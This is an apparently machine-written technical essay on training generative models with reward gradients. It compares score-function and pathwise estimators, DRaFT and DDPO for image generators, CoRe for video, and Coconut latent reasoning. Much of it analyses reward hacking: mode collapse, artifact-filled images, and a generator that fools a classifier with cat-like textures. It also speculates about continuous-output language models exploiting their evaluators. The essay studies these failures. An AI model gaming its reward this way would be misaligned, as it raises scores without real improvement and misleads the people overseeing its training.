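# Latent reasoning, continuous-output language models and the return of pathwise reward gradients

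## Two ways to turn a reward into a gradient

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, a neural network computes a vector, turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. That token becomes part of the input for the next position. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then usually train it again with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, an evaluator (a program, a learned model or a person) gives it a score called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable.

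Neural networks mostly learn by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to work backwards from a final number and compute its derivative with respect to every parameter. This does not work for a reward on ordinary generated text, because the evaluator scores discrete tokens. No token lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the reward has no derivative in that direction. Reinforcement learning for language models therefore relies on methods that use the reward's value without differentiating it.

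Some newer models remove part of the obstacle. One kind reasons in hidden vectors instead of written words, another outputs vectors and converts them into tokens at the end, and a third starts from random noise and refines a whole passage in a continuous space. In such models the reward's derivative can, at least in principle, propagate back to the parameters, as it already does in DRaFT, which trains image generators by backpropagating a reward through their sampling steps. This may not be an improvement, because the derivative gives the optimizer the direction in which the score rises fastest, and that may be toward outputs the evaluator misjudges. The open questions are how far the derivative can now propagate and whether discrete tokens had made evaluators' mistakes harder to exploit.

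### The score-function gradient and the pathwise gradient

Let x be a random sample from a distribution p(x; θ), where θ is the parameter to train, and let R(x) be its reward. The goal of training is to raise the average reward E[R(x)], which requires its derivative with respect to θ. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) groups methods for estimating this derivative by whether they differentiate the probabilities or differentiate the reward together with the path that led to the sample.

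The score-function gradient differentiates the probabilities. Write the average reward as a sum of p(x; θ) · R(x) over all possible samples. Only p depends on θ, and the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, so the sum becomes an average again:

∇E[R(x)] = E[ R(x) · ∇log p(x; θ) ]

One draws a sample, computes the parameter change that would make it more likely, and multiplies that change by the reward. This uses only the value of R, so R can be anything that returns a number. Several groups derived this estimator in the 1960s, one of them for designing nuclear reactors. In machine learning it is best known as REINFORCE.

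Nearly everyone refines this estimate by subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from R(x). The average of ∇log p(x; θ) is zero, so this does not change the mean of the estimate. A good baseline removes a lot of noise.

The pathwise gradient (or reparameterization gradient) works differently. It requires a recipe x = g(θ, ε) that produces the sample from the parameter and some independent noise ε. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ the recipe is x = μ + σε. Once the noise has a value, everything downstream of it is an ordinary function of θ, and the chain rule applies:

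∇E[R(x)] = E[ R′(x) · dx/dθ ]

A pathwise update uses the gradient of the reward itself, so each sample gives a direction that increases the reward. A score-function update estimates that direction by comparing the rewards of different samples.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Let x = θ + ε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the reward be R(x) = −(x − 3)². The reward is highest at x = 3, so training that starts from θ = 0 should push θ upwards. The average reward is −(θ − 3)² − 1, and its derivative at θ = 0 is 6.

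For the pathwise gradient, R′(x) = −2(x − 3) and dx/dθ = 1, so one draw gives 6 − 2ε, which has mean 6 and variance 4.

The score-function gradient multiplies the reward by ∇log p(x; θ) = x − θ, which equals ε at θ = 0. One draw gives −ε(ε − 3)², or −ε³ + 6ε² − 9ε. The second, fourth and sixth moments of a standard normal are 1, 3 and 15, so the mean is again 6, the mean square is 258, and the variance is 258 − 36 = 222. If we subtract the mean reward, −10, as a baseline, one draw gives −ε³ + 6ε² + ε. The mean is still 6, but the mean square falls to 118 and the variance to 82. The optimal constant baseline, −12, gives a slightly lower variance of 78.

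| Estimator | Value for one draw ε | Mean | Variance | Draws with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 6 − 2ε | 6 | 4 | about 0.1% |
| Score-function, no baseline | −ε³ + 6ε² − 9ε | 6 | 222 | 50% |
| Score-function, mean reward as baseline | −ε³ + 6ε² + ε | 6 | 82 | about 6% |

The last column probably shows the difference more clearly than the variances do. Without a baseline, every reward in this example is negative, so each update makes the sample it drew less likely, and half of the updates move θ away from 3. The method finds the right answer only because it pushes θ away from bad samples harder than from good ones. Matching the precision of one pathwise draw requires averaging 56 score-function draws without the baseline, or 21 with it.

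The gap between the two variances widens with dimension. If x has 100 coordinates, each with its own parameter, its own noise and the same target of 3, and their rewards are summed, the pathwise variance for any one parameter stays at 4. The score-function variance, with the mean reward as baseline, rises from 82 to 3,844, because each parameter's term is multiplied by the full reward, and 99 of the 100 parts of that reward don't depend on that parameter. More generally, Mohamed and colleagues show that for rewards with bounded slope, the variance of the pathwise gradient has a bound that does not grow with dimension.

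Pathwise gradients don't always have less noise, though. If the reward is cos(10x), which oscillates quickly, the slope is large and keeps changing sign. The pathwise variance is then about 50, against about 0.5 for the score-function gradient. Mohamed and colleagues found the same reversal in their plots for oscillating and sharply peaked functions. They also point out that in machine learning the function being differentiated is usually learned, so its sharpness changes during training. A learned evaluator with a jagged surface could plausibly make the pathwise gradient the noisier of the two.

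### Same objective, different requirements

Where both estimators are valid, they estimate the same gradient of the same average reward, so choosing between them does not change what training aims at. An output that earns a high score for bad reasons is equally a maximum under either. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025), which trains image generators with a score-function method, notes that the two alternatives it considers agree in expectation over the same random sampling process but differ in variance and in what each sample requires.

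A pathwise gradient through a multi-step generator requires memory, because the internal values of every step it differentiates through have to be stored or recomputed. The score-function gradient can be computed one step at a time.

The other requirement is that the derivative exists and carries information. When it doesn't, the pathwise gradient can fail without warning. Take x = θ + ε again, but let the reward be 1 if x exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Raising θ from 0 increases the average reward at a rate of about 0.0044, and the mean of the score-function gradient equals that rate exactly. The pathwise estimate is zero on every draw because the reward is flat on both sides of the jump, so more samples do not help. Tighkhorshid and colleagues faced this problem in practice when they rewarded images for the size of their compressed JPEG files. That size is a whole number of bytes and does not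 respond to tiny changes in the image, so a pathwise method would have had no useful gradient.

The score-function gradient is wrong when θ changes which outcomes are possible, as with a uniform distribution between 0 and θ. A language model normally assigns every token a positive probability, so this rarely matters for text.

### How language models use the score-function gradient

For a language model, the sample is a whole answer. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the network computes anyway, so the score-function gradient is easy to compute. But the gradient has high variance, and the methods in use differ mostly in how they reduce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after the text-prediction stage, treats them as variations on one formula. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization)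 trains a second network to predict the reward from each unfinished answer and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops that network and computes the baseline from the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the evaluator scores each. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a math problem are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The optimizer raises or lowers the log-probability of an answer's tokens in proportion to this advantage, which is the same for every token in the answer. A clipping rule stops the update for tokens whose probability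 has already moved far enough in the desired direction, and an optional penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Lambert notes that much recent training for reasoning is done without the penalty. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the gradient.

At no point does GRPO ask why an answer scored well.

### Three places where differentiation stops

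A current reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought and then an answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, set the process up as a prompt, a sampled chain of thought, a sampled answer, and a reward. A derivative that starts from the reward and travels back towards the parameters meets three obstacles on the way:

1. Sampled reasoning tokens. Each step of the chain of thought ends in a draw from the vocabulary, and the next step starts from the token that came up.
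2. The decoding of the answer. The evaluator receives definite text. The same goes for tool calls, since a search engine or a code interpreter needs an actual query or an actual program, and no derivative passes through its reply.
3. An evaluator that is a program or a person. A verifier, meaning a program that checks the finished answer, returns "correct" or "incorrect" and is flat everywhere else. A person's judgement has no derivative that anyone can compute.

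Sampling tokens is an obstacle because tokens are discrete, not because sampling is random. The normal distribution was random too, and it had a usable path. Tokens also have a path. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) starts from the known trick of adding a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picking the token with the largest total. This draws tokens with exactly the right frequencies. But a small change in the parameters nearly always leaves the same token with the largest total, and very occasionally switches to a different one. The path is therefore flat with jumps, and the pathwise gradient is zero for the same reason as with the reward that jumped at x = 3.

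Removing one of these obstacles leaves the other two. For example, a reward model, a neural network that scores text and often stands in for human raters, is differentiable with respect to its input vectors. In ordinary training, however, those vectors are the stored embeddings of discrete tokens, so the derivative can't be carried back past the tokens to the model that generated them. Developers who train against a reward model with PPO or GRPO therefore use only its score, not its gradient.

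*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes latent reasoning as the ordinary loop without decoding, so the network's output vector goes straight into the next step as a latent thought. Coconut, for example, feeds hidden states back in this way. This lets each step pass on far more information, since by the survey's estimate a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers about 41,000. It also makes the chain of thought differentiable from end to end. But if the model then writes its answer in tokens and a verifier checks them, the reward's derivative still doesn't reach the chain of thought.

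Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, with sampled reasoning and a differentiable end. In place of sampling an answer and checking it, they take a known reference answer and use the log-probability that the model assigns to it, given the chain of thought, as the reward. That removes both the decoded answer and the verifier. The chain of thought still consists of sampled tokens, and the gradient splits into two terms:

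E[ log π(answer | prompt, thought) · ∇log π(thought | prompt) + ∇log π(answer | prompt, thought) ]

Here π stands for the model's probabilities. The left-hand term is plain REINFORCE on the chain of thought. The right-hand term is a direct derivative, the same one used in supervised training on the reference answer. A single training run can therefore combine a differentiable part with a score-function part, so for any new architecture one has to ask which parameters receive which kind of gradient.

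Their results suggest that the split matters. On mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, the log-probability reward did about as well as a right-or-wrong reward, or better. On long answers that no program can check, the chain of thought shrank early in training and stayed very short, and the models performed about as well as models trained with supervision and no chain of thought. Most of the learning on these long answers may have come from the direct term, with the noisier REINFORCE term contributing little. The experiments do not isolate this, and the researchers offer only hypotheses about why the chain of thought shrank.

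### Getting a derivative past a token

Relaxation replaces the single token with a weighted mixture of token embeddings, so the output can change by small amounts. The standard method is Gumbel-softmax. Jang and colleagues still add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, but instead of picking the largest total, they divide all the totals by a temperature τ and apply a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose the totals for three tokens are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. At τ = 1 the weights are about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, but at τ = 0.1 they are 0.993, 0.007 and practically zero, which is almost a definite choice. The derivative is now well defined, but for a slightly different problem, in which the rest of the computation receives a blend instead of a single token. Lowering the temperature brings this problem closer to the true one but makes the gradient noisier, so they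 start with a high temperature and lower it during training, always keeping it above zero. In their tests on small images of handwritten digits, a model with categorical hidden variables reached a loss of 101.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 110.6 with the score-function gradient (lower is better). That model had twenty variables with ten categories each, a much smaller problem than a chain of thought over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

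The straight-through estimator keeps the definite token but replaces the true derivative with an approximation. In the forward direction, the model picks a token as usual. In the backward direction, the computation treats that pick as the identity function, so the derivative passes through unchanged (*Categorical Policies*, 2025, gives the formula). A common hybrid uses the definite token forwards and the slope of the Gumbel-softmax blend backwards. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off for this hybrid, with a low temperature giving little bias but a lot of variance. The straight-through estimator gives the next step a real token, but its gradient is biased, sometimes badly. For example, a coin might give z = 1 with probability θ and z = 0 otherwise, with reward (z − 0.45)². The reward is 0.3025 for a one and 0.2025 for a zero, so raising θ always increases the expected reward,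 at a rate of 0.1. The plain straight-through estimate averages the reward's slope at the two outcomes, 1.1 and −0.9, weighted by their probabilities. At θ = 0.3 that average is −0.3, so the estimate would push θ in the wrong direction even with unlimited samples.

Both techniques address the tokens but not the evaluator. They multiply by the derivative of the score with respect to the token's vector, and a verifier provides no such derivative.

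### Evaluator exploitation

Evaluator exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. If a reward model has learned from raters who tended to prefer long answers, a language model can score higher by padding its answers. Lambert mentions this length bias as a known complication. He regards the reward in such training as a proxy at best, which makes over-optimization a constant risk.

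Score-function training does not prevent it. Tighkhorshid and colleagues used PPO to train a fast image generator to match a slower one. The reward was the similarity between the two generators' images, as measured by frozen image-recognition networks. It kept rising after image quality had levelled off, and with longer training the images developed artifacts. Since the reward was no longer a reliable guide to when to stop, they used a separate quality measure to decide how long to train. Scoring with four networks at once helped somewhat.

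They also argue that pathwise training is more prone to exploiting the evaluator. Each pathwise update goes wherever the evaluator's slope points, even when that earns a higher score for a picture that is no better. A score-function method follows the slope only on average, and sampling noise blurs its finer details. This account of the mechanism seems right, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. With the same reward and budget, PPO reached an image-quality distance of 18.84 against 21.72 for direct backpropagation when one network did the scoring, and 18.60 against 19.76 with four (lower is better). The backpropagation runs also used a noiseless sampler and differentiated through only part of the sampling chain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The distance also measures general image quality, not exploitation specifically. Text may add a problem that images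 don't have, because a model that outputs vectors instead of tokens may give its evaluator points that correspond to no text.

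## Image and video generators trained by backpropagating a reward

Image diffusion models have none of the three obstacles that block a reward's derivative in a language model. Their values are continuous from the initial noise to the finished image, no step selects a token from a vocabulary, and the evaluator is often a neural network that takes pixels as input. They therefore show how pathwise reward gradients behave when nothing blocks them.

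A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Developers add random noise to training images and train a network to estimate what they added. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. Stable Diffusion, the image generator used in much of this work, does this on a compressed version of the image called a latent, and a decoder network turns the last latent into pixels. Derivatives pass through this decoder because it is an ordinary network, unlike the decoding step of a language model.

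### How DRaFT works

DRaFT stands for Direct Reward Fine-Tuning. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher with several reward models. Their sampler is deterministic, so the initial noise is the only random ingredient. At step t, with the noisy state x_t and the prompt c, the sampler computes

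x̂ = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} · x̂ + σ_{t−1} · ε_θ(x_t, c, t)

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and α_t and σ_t are fixed numbers that set how much image and how much noise a state contains at step t. The first line estimates the clean image, and the second mixes that estimate with a smaller amount of the estimated noise. Fifty of these steps in a row make up one differentiable function of the parameters θ, the prompt and the starting noise, which has the form x = g(θ, ε) that a pathwise gradient requires.

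One training iteration then has four parts:

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise.
2. Run the 50 sampling steps and decode the result into an image.
3. Score the image with the reward model.
4. Backpropagate the score through the reward model, the decoder and the sampling steps, and move the parameters in the direction that raises it.

Clark and colleagues reduce the memory the backward pass needs in two ways. They freeze the original weights and train only small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They also store only the input to each sampling step and recompute everything else when the backward pass reaches that step. With these savings, a small training run takes about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU chips. AlignProp, a method by Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues from the same period, also backpropagates a differentiable reward through the sampling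 steps.

The experiments used three main reward models. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and PickScore use both the prompt and the image, and were trained on people's choices between pairs of generated images.

### Why differentiating through fewer steps worked better

Clark and colleagues also tried stopping the backward pass early. In DRaFT-K the sampler still runs all 50 steps forwards, but the derivative travels back through only the last K of them. This gives a biased gradient, because it leaves out everything the parameters did in the earlier steps. It nevertheless reached much higher rewards after the same 10,000 training iterations:

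| Model | Sampling steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, before training | none | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 | 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, with extra noise draws | 0.3536 |

The likely reason is that gradients explode over long chains. To reach an early step, the derivative has to pass through every later step, and each one can magnify it. If every step magnified small changes by 10%, the contribution of the first of 50 steps would be magnified about 107 times. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew with K. Clipping the gradient to a very small size helped full backpropagation substantially but did not close the gap. They also found that for K above 30 the gradient was almost at right angles to the one-step gradient, so the two pushed the parameters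 in nearly unrelated directions. A language model that reasons through many latent thoughts in a row forms a similar chain and could have the same problem.

Training through one step still changes the whole sampling process, because every step uses the same parameters. When the researchers used the trained parameters for only the last few steps, the images changed little. Using them for at least the last 10 to 20 steps changed the images substantially.

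DRaFT-LV, the low-variance variant, computes several reward gradients from each generated image. It adds the small amount of noise that belongs to the last sampling step, denoises the image again and differentiates the reward through that one denoising. It repeats this with fresh noise and sums the gradients, which gives a less noisy result than a single gradient. With two repeats, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1, for about 10% more computation.

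The group also trained a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished, noisy state, and used its derivative in place of the derivative through the remaining steps. This did better than backpropagating through all 50 steps but worse than the truncated versions. One difficulty was that the critic predicted poorly when the state was still mostly noise.

### What the optimized generators produced

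With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, the images improved at first, but the generator later collapsed and repeatedly produced nearly the same high-scoring picture. The prompts were 45 common animals, and the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a picture gets the same score for all of them. Nothing in the objective rewards variety, so collapsing is one way to maximize the reward.

Other rewards led to other kinds of exploitation. Clark and colleagues used a differentiable version of the JPEG algorithm to reward images that are hard to compress. Over-optimization filled the pictures with fine texture until they lost their content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. When the reward was the similarity between prompt and image, as measured by the CLIP network, similarity rose but image quality fell after many training steps. A generator trained on human-preference scores sometimes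 produced elaborate images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

One experiment deliberately exploited an evaluator, an image classifier, by training the generator so that its pictures of, say, a mouse would be classified as "cat". The animals mostly kept the shape of a mouse but had cat-like textures. The classifier relied heavily on texture, and the gradient led the generator to that weakness without anyone having to know about it beforehand. This is probably the paper's clearest demonstration of why a reward gradient is risky.

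Checking a gain with a second evaluator gives an estimate of how much of it is specific to the first. Training DRaFT-1 directly on HPSv2 raised that score from 0.2695 to 0.3467, whereas training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score to only 0.2875, less than a quarter of the direct gain. Some of the difference must come from real disagreement between the two scores, which are based on human judgments made in different settings, rather than from exploitation. But the result suggests that a large part of the improvement on any one reward model doesn't carry over even to a similar one.

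Attempts to prevent collapse had limited success. Randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, even 95% of them, did not prevent it. Adding a reward for differences between the images in a batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized. Shrinking the LoRA matrices after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to the original model, worked best. When the generator was trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, this method beat both stopping early and penalizing distance from the original model during training. It reduces the exploitation by undoing some of the optimization, but the reward model remains as exploitable as before.

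### The score-function alternative

DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), which Kevin Black and colleagues published in 2023, trains the same kind of generator without differentiating the reward. It uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, so each new state is a draw from a normal distribution. The network sets the mean μ of that distribution, and the sampling schedule sets its standard deviation σ. Each draw then has a log-probability, just as a sampled token has, and the score-function gradient for the whole image is

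E[ (R − b) · Σ ∇log p(next state | current state) ]

where R is the reward of the finished image, b is a baseline and the sum runs over the sampling steps. For a normal distribution, the derivative of log p with respect to the mean is the drawn noise ε divided by σ. If an image scores above the baseline, each step's mean therefore moves toward the noise that the sampler happened to draw, and if it scores below, the mean moves away. All steps share one reward, as all tokens of an answer do in GRPO.

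In the test on aesthetic scores, DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach a score of 7.4. Clark and colleagues estimate that DRaFT raises the score more than 200 times faster. That figure measures only speed, not which method produces better images at a given score.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, fit DRaFT, DDPO and many later methods into one template. In each method, training moves the network's denoising direction toward the pretrained model's direction plus a guidance term. Ideally the guidance term points from the current noisy state toward states from which the expected final reward is higher. Nobody can compute this ideal guidance exactly for large images, so the methods estimate it. Leaving out a factor common to both, the two kinds of estimate from one draw are

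first-order: σ · ∇R

zeroth-order: R · ε

The first-order estimate is a pathwise gradient for one sampling step and the zeroth-order estimate is a score-function gradient, so their averages are equal when both are computed from the same finished image.

In practice, the two kinds of estimate go wrong at opposite ends of the sampling process. Zeroth-order estimates are unbiased, but their variance becomes high near the end, when little noise remains in the image. By then a single step changes the image very little, so most of the difference in reward between two images has some other cause. First-order estimates have low variance throughout, but many of them are badly biased at the beginning because the method saves time by scoring a one-step guess of the finished image. From a very noisy state, that guess is a blurred average of many possible images, and the reward model's gradient on a blurred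 image is a poor guide to its gradient on a sharp one.

DRaFT avoids this particular bias by running the sampler to the end and scoring the finished image. In the template of Lee and colleagues, DRaFT-K applies this guidance only at the last K steps, while DDPO applies it at every step. Comparing truncated backpropagation with a score-function method therefore also means comparing training on late refinements with training on the whole process, which makes it harder to attribute any difference in exploitation to the gradient itself.

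### PPO against backpropagation with the same reward

This difficulty also affects the previous section's comparison, in which Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained fast image generators to match slow ones. Their PPO runs followed the style of DDPO. The one-network reward used CLIP, and the four-network reward added three others.

On ImageNet-64, a collection of small images, the fast generator took 8 steps instead of 256. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 5 steps instead of 50. FID measures quality as a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The ranges are standard deviations across training runs.

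| Setting and reward | FID before training | FID with PPO | FID with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP | 35.04 | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet-64, four networks | 35.04 | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, CLIP | 31.45 | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, four networks | 31.45 | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

The ImageNet-64 results are weak evidence that PPO has an advantage, because the ranges overlap and PPO's learning rate was three times higher. The COCO results are stronger evidence, because the learning rates were equal and the gaps are several times the spread between runs. PPO also captured more of the variety in the real photographs, with coverage of 0.668 against 0.600 for backpropagation when both used the CLIP reward, and 0.681 against 0.631 when both used the four-network reward. Recall, another measure of diversity, was very slightly higher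 for backpropagation with the four-network reward.

On COCO, backpropagating the CLIP reward made the images slightly worse, as measured by FID. The generator may have increased CLIP similarity without improving the images, or it may have barely learned anything. FID alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The backpropagation runs used a noiseless sampler and a truncated backward pass, which also complicates the COCO results. A fast generator moves from noise to image in a few large steps, and the early steps may need the most correction. If so, truncation could explain much of the gap even if the runs did not differ in exploitation.

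The comparison also gives both methods the same training budget without matching the reward they reach. A pathwise method may raise the reward faster, so its images could resemble those PPO would produce with more training. A better test would train both methods until they reach the same reward, or move the same distance from the starting model, and then compare the images. If backpropagation still gave worse images at equal reward, that would be good evidence that the pathwise gradient itself leads to more exploitation.

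Tighkhorshid and colleagues eventually saw artifacts with PPO too, when they continued a Stable Diffusion run for 50 rounds instead of the planned 20. The images kept their quality for a few rounds past the planned 20, but artifacts had appeared by round 35.

The researchers explain this with linear algebra. An encoder such as CLIP turns an image of several hundred thousand numbers into a much shorter vector. At any image, there must then be many directions in which a small change leaves that vector, and therefore the reward, the same to first order. Once the generator matches its target in the directions that affect the vector, training can move the image along these other directions without the reward correcting this. Adding encoders leaves fewer such directions, because a change must then leave all the vectors the same. This is consistent with the four-network reward giving the best FID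 in both settings. A reward that compares images pixel by pixel has far fewer exploitable directions, and the researchers expect exploitation to begin later with it, but it also trained more slowly.

This explanation covers only part of the problem, because a pathwise gradient provides no direction to follow where the reward is flat. The mouse that Clark and colleagues turned into a "cat" shows a different kind of exploitation, in which the evaluator responds strongly to a change that a person would consider irrelevant. In such cases, one would expect a pathwise gradient to be more dangerous than a score-function gradient.

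### A reward model that reads latents

Some recent systems further shorten the path between the evaluator and the generator by using reward models that score a video's latents directly, even while these are still noisy. This avoids decoding the video into pixels, which takes a lot of computation. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied training a generator against such a reward model, using Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters.

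The reward model passes features from a middle layer of the generator through a small network, the reward head, which returns a score. The head is first trained on pairs of better and worse videos and then frozen. Each generator update runs most of the sampling process without storing gradients, takes one more denoising step, scores the result and backpropagates through that single step. This is close to DRaFT-1, except that it scores an unfinished latent instead of a finished image.

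Without further restriction, the reward rose to about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed a grid pattern by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100.

Su and colleagues then added an anchor by continuing to train the generator on real videos with its original objective alongside the reward. In one anchored run, the mean reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps. Dynamic degree, the percentage of test videos with substantial motion, fell from 68.06 (49 of 72 videos) to 27.78 (20 of 72). Imaging quality fell only from 67.91 to 64.23. The consistency of the main subject from frame to frame improved because little changes between frames in a nearly still video, so anyone checking only the reward and the consistency score would have thought training was going well.

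The anchored runs don't all give the same result, however. In another of the paper's results, for a frozen reward model at step 500, motion is close to its starting level and imaging quality is down to about 60. A training curve over 2,500 steps with the anchor shows no clear rise in reward. It seems well supported that a frozen latent reward model gives poor results, but the kind of damage evidently varies from run to run.

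The generated latents also moved away from the reward model's training data. In one frozen-reward run, Su and colleagues found that the features of real and generated videos were almost perfectly separable, with only 1.3% of a sample's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated samples lay beyond the real ones, in a region where the head had never been trained and gave uniformly high scores.

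Su and colleagues give three reasons why this happens so quickly with latents. First, the input is continuous, so small changes can move the reward, unlike the discrete token edits of a language model. Second, no decoder stands between the generator's output and the reward model. Third, the gradient passes through only one denoising step and then through layers that the generator and the reward model share, so an update can raise the score by changing the latent or by changing the features that the frozen head receives. All three reasons are plausible, and a language model whose output vectors went directly into a reward model would meet at least the first two conditions. But the experiments vary the reward model and the training objective, not these properties, so they don't show how much each one matters.

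A better reward model delayed the problem. The researchers built versions on four layers of the generator and counted the updates until dynamic degree fell below 30%. The version whose scores correlated best with imaging quality (0.54) lasted 850 updates, and the one with the weakest correlation (0.37) lasted 290. The other two fell in between, in the same order as their correlations. Four versions are few, but the pattern suggests that a more accurate reward model delays the problem without removing its cause.

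### Retraining the reward model along with the generator

CoRe addresses this problem by training the reward head alongside the generator instead of freezing it. Before each generator update, the head takes five to ten training steps on videos that the current generator has just produced. It learns to score good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones, such as those with little or unstable motion. Without the poor real videos, the head could separate real from generated by relying on small artifacts that no viewer would notice, and its gradient would then train the generator to remove those artifacts instead of making better videos.

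CoRe also changes the generator's objective. Previously, the loss pushed the generated video's score up toward a fixed target of 0.9. The retrained head gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached that target and the loss kept pushing the score up. In CoRe, the target is the score of a real video for the same prompt. Once the generated video scores as high, which happened on 44% of the generator's updates, the reward's gradient is zero. Another term keeps the generated video's features close to those of the matching real video, and the anchor on real data remains.

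Retraining the head alone was not enough. With the fixed target but no anchoring of features, dynamic degree rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, and then fell to between 17 and 19. With the full method, dynamic degree was 86.72 at step 600. The average over six quality measures was 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original model, although imaging quality and subject consistency were lower than before training. On VBench, a broader test of video generators, the total score rose from 83.96 to 84.92.

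These gains are uncertain. The appendix lists two more runs with the same objective, and their averages on the six measures at step 600 are about 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original model. An unanchored run reached 83.60 at step 300, before it collapsed, so early stopping could have given nearly the same result if someone had known when to stop. The runs are also short. According to the schedule in the appendix, much of the training up to step 600 updated only the reward head, so the generator had received only about 300 updates by then. The slower of the unanchored runs lost its motion somewhere between 200 and 550 generator updates, so it is still unclear whether CoRe prevents the collapse or postpones it.

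The most convincing evidence for the method comes from a narrower comparison in which both runs started from the same checkpoint. After 100 further generator updates, dynamic degree was 56.9 with the fixed target and 69.4 with the relative one. Both runs retrained the reward head throughout, so the difference comes from having a point at which training stops pushing the generator's score higher.

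## Hidden-state reasoning in Coconut and looped models

Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) makes a language model's reasoning differentiable from end to end, as image generators are, but the model still writes its answer in tokens. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built it on GPT-2, a small, old language model, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

Each latent thought is the model's last hidden state, fed straight back in where the next token's embedding would normally go. A special token after the question opens this latent mode, and another closes it after a fixed number of latent thoughts. The model then writes its answer as ordinary text. If f_θ stands for the network, the thoughts are

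h₁ = f_θ(question)

h₂ = f_θ(question, h₁)

h₃ = f_θ(question, h₁, h₂)

and so on. None of these lines contains a random draw, so the same question and parameters always produce the same thoughts.

### Replacing written steps in stages

No dataset contains correct latent thoughts, so Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and replaced the steps with latent thoughts in stages. Suppose a solution reads "3 × 4 = 12", "12 + 5 = 17", "17 × 2 = 34". The model first learns to write all of it. In the next stage, two latent thoughts replace "3 × 4 = 12", and the model writes the rest. Each later stage replaces another step with two more thoughts, until the model produces six thoughts and then only the answer. The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so the thoughts have no targets of their own and are trained only to make that text more probable.

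The researchers tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a graph of statements.

| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8K accuracy (%) | ProsQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, fixed "pause" tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |

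The model in the fourth row had the same thoughts and the same unbroken derivative from the answer back to each of them, but it did no better than a model without any reasoning. Evidently GPT-2 could not learn to reason in vectors from a usable gradient path alone, and also needed the written solutions as a guide.

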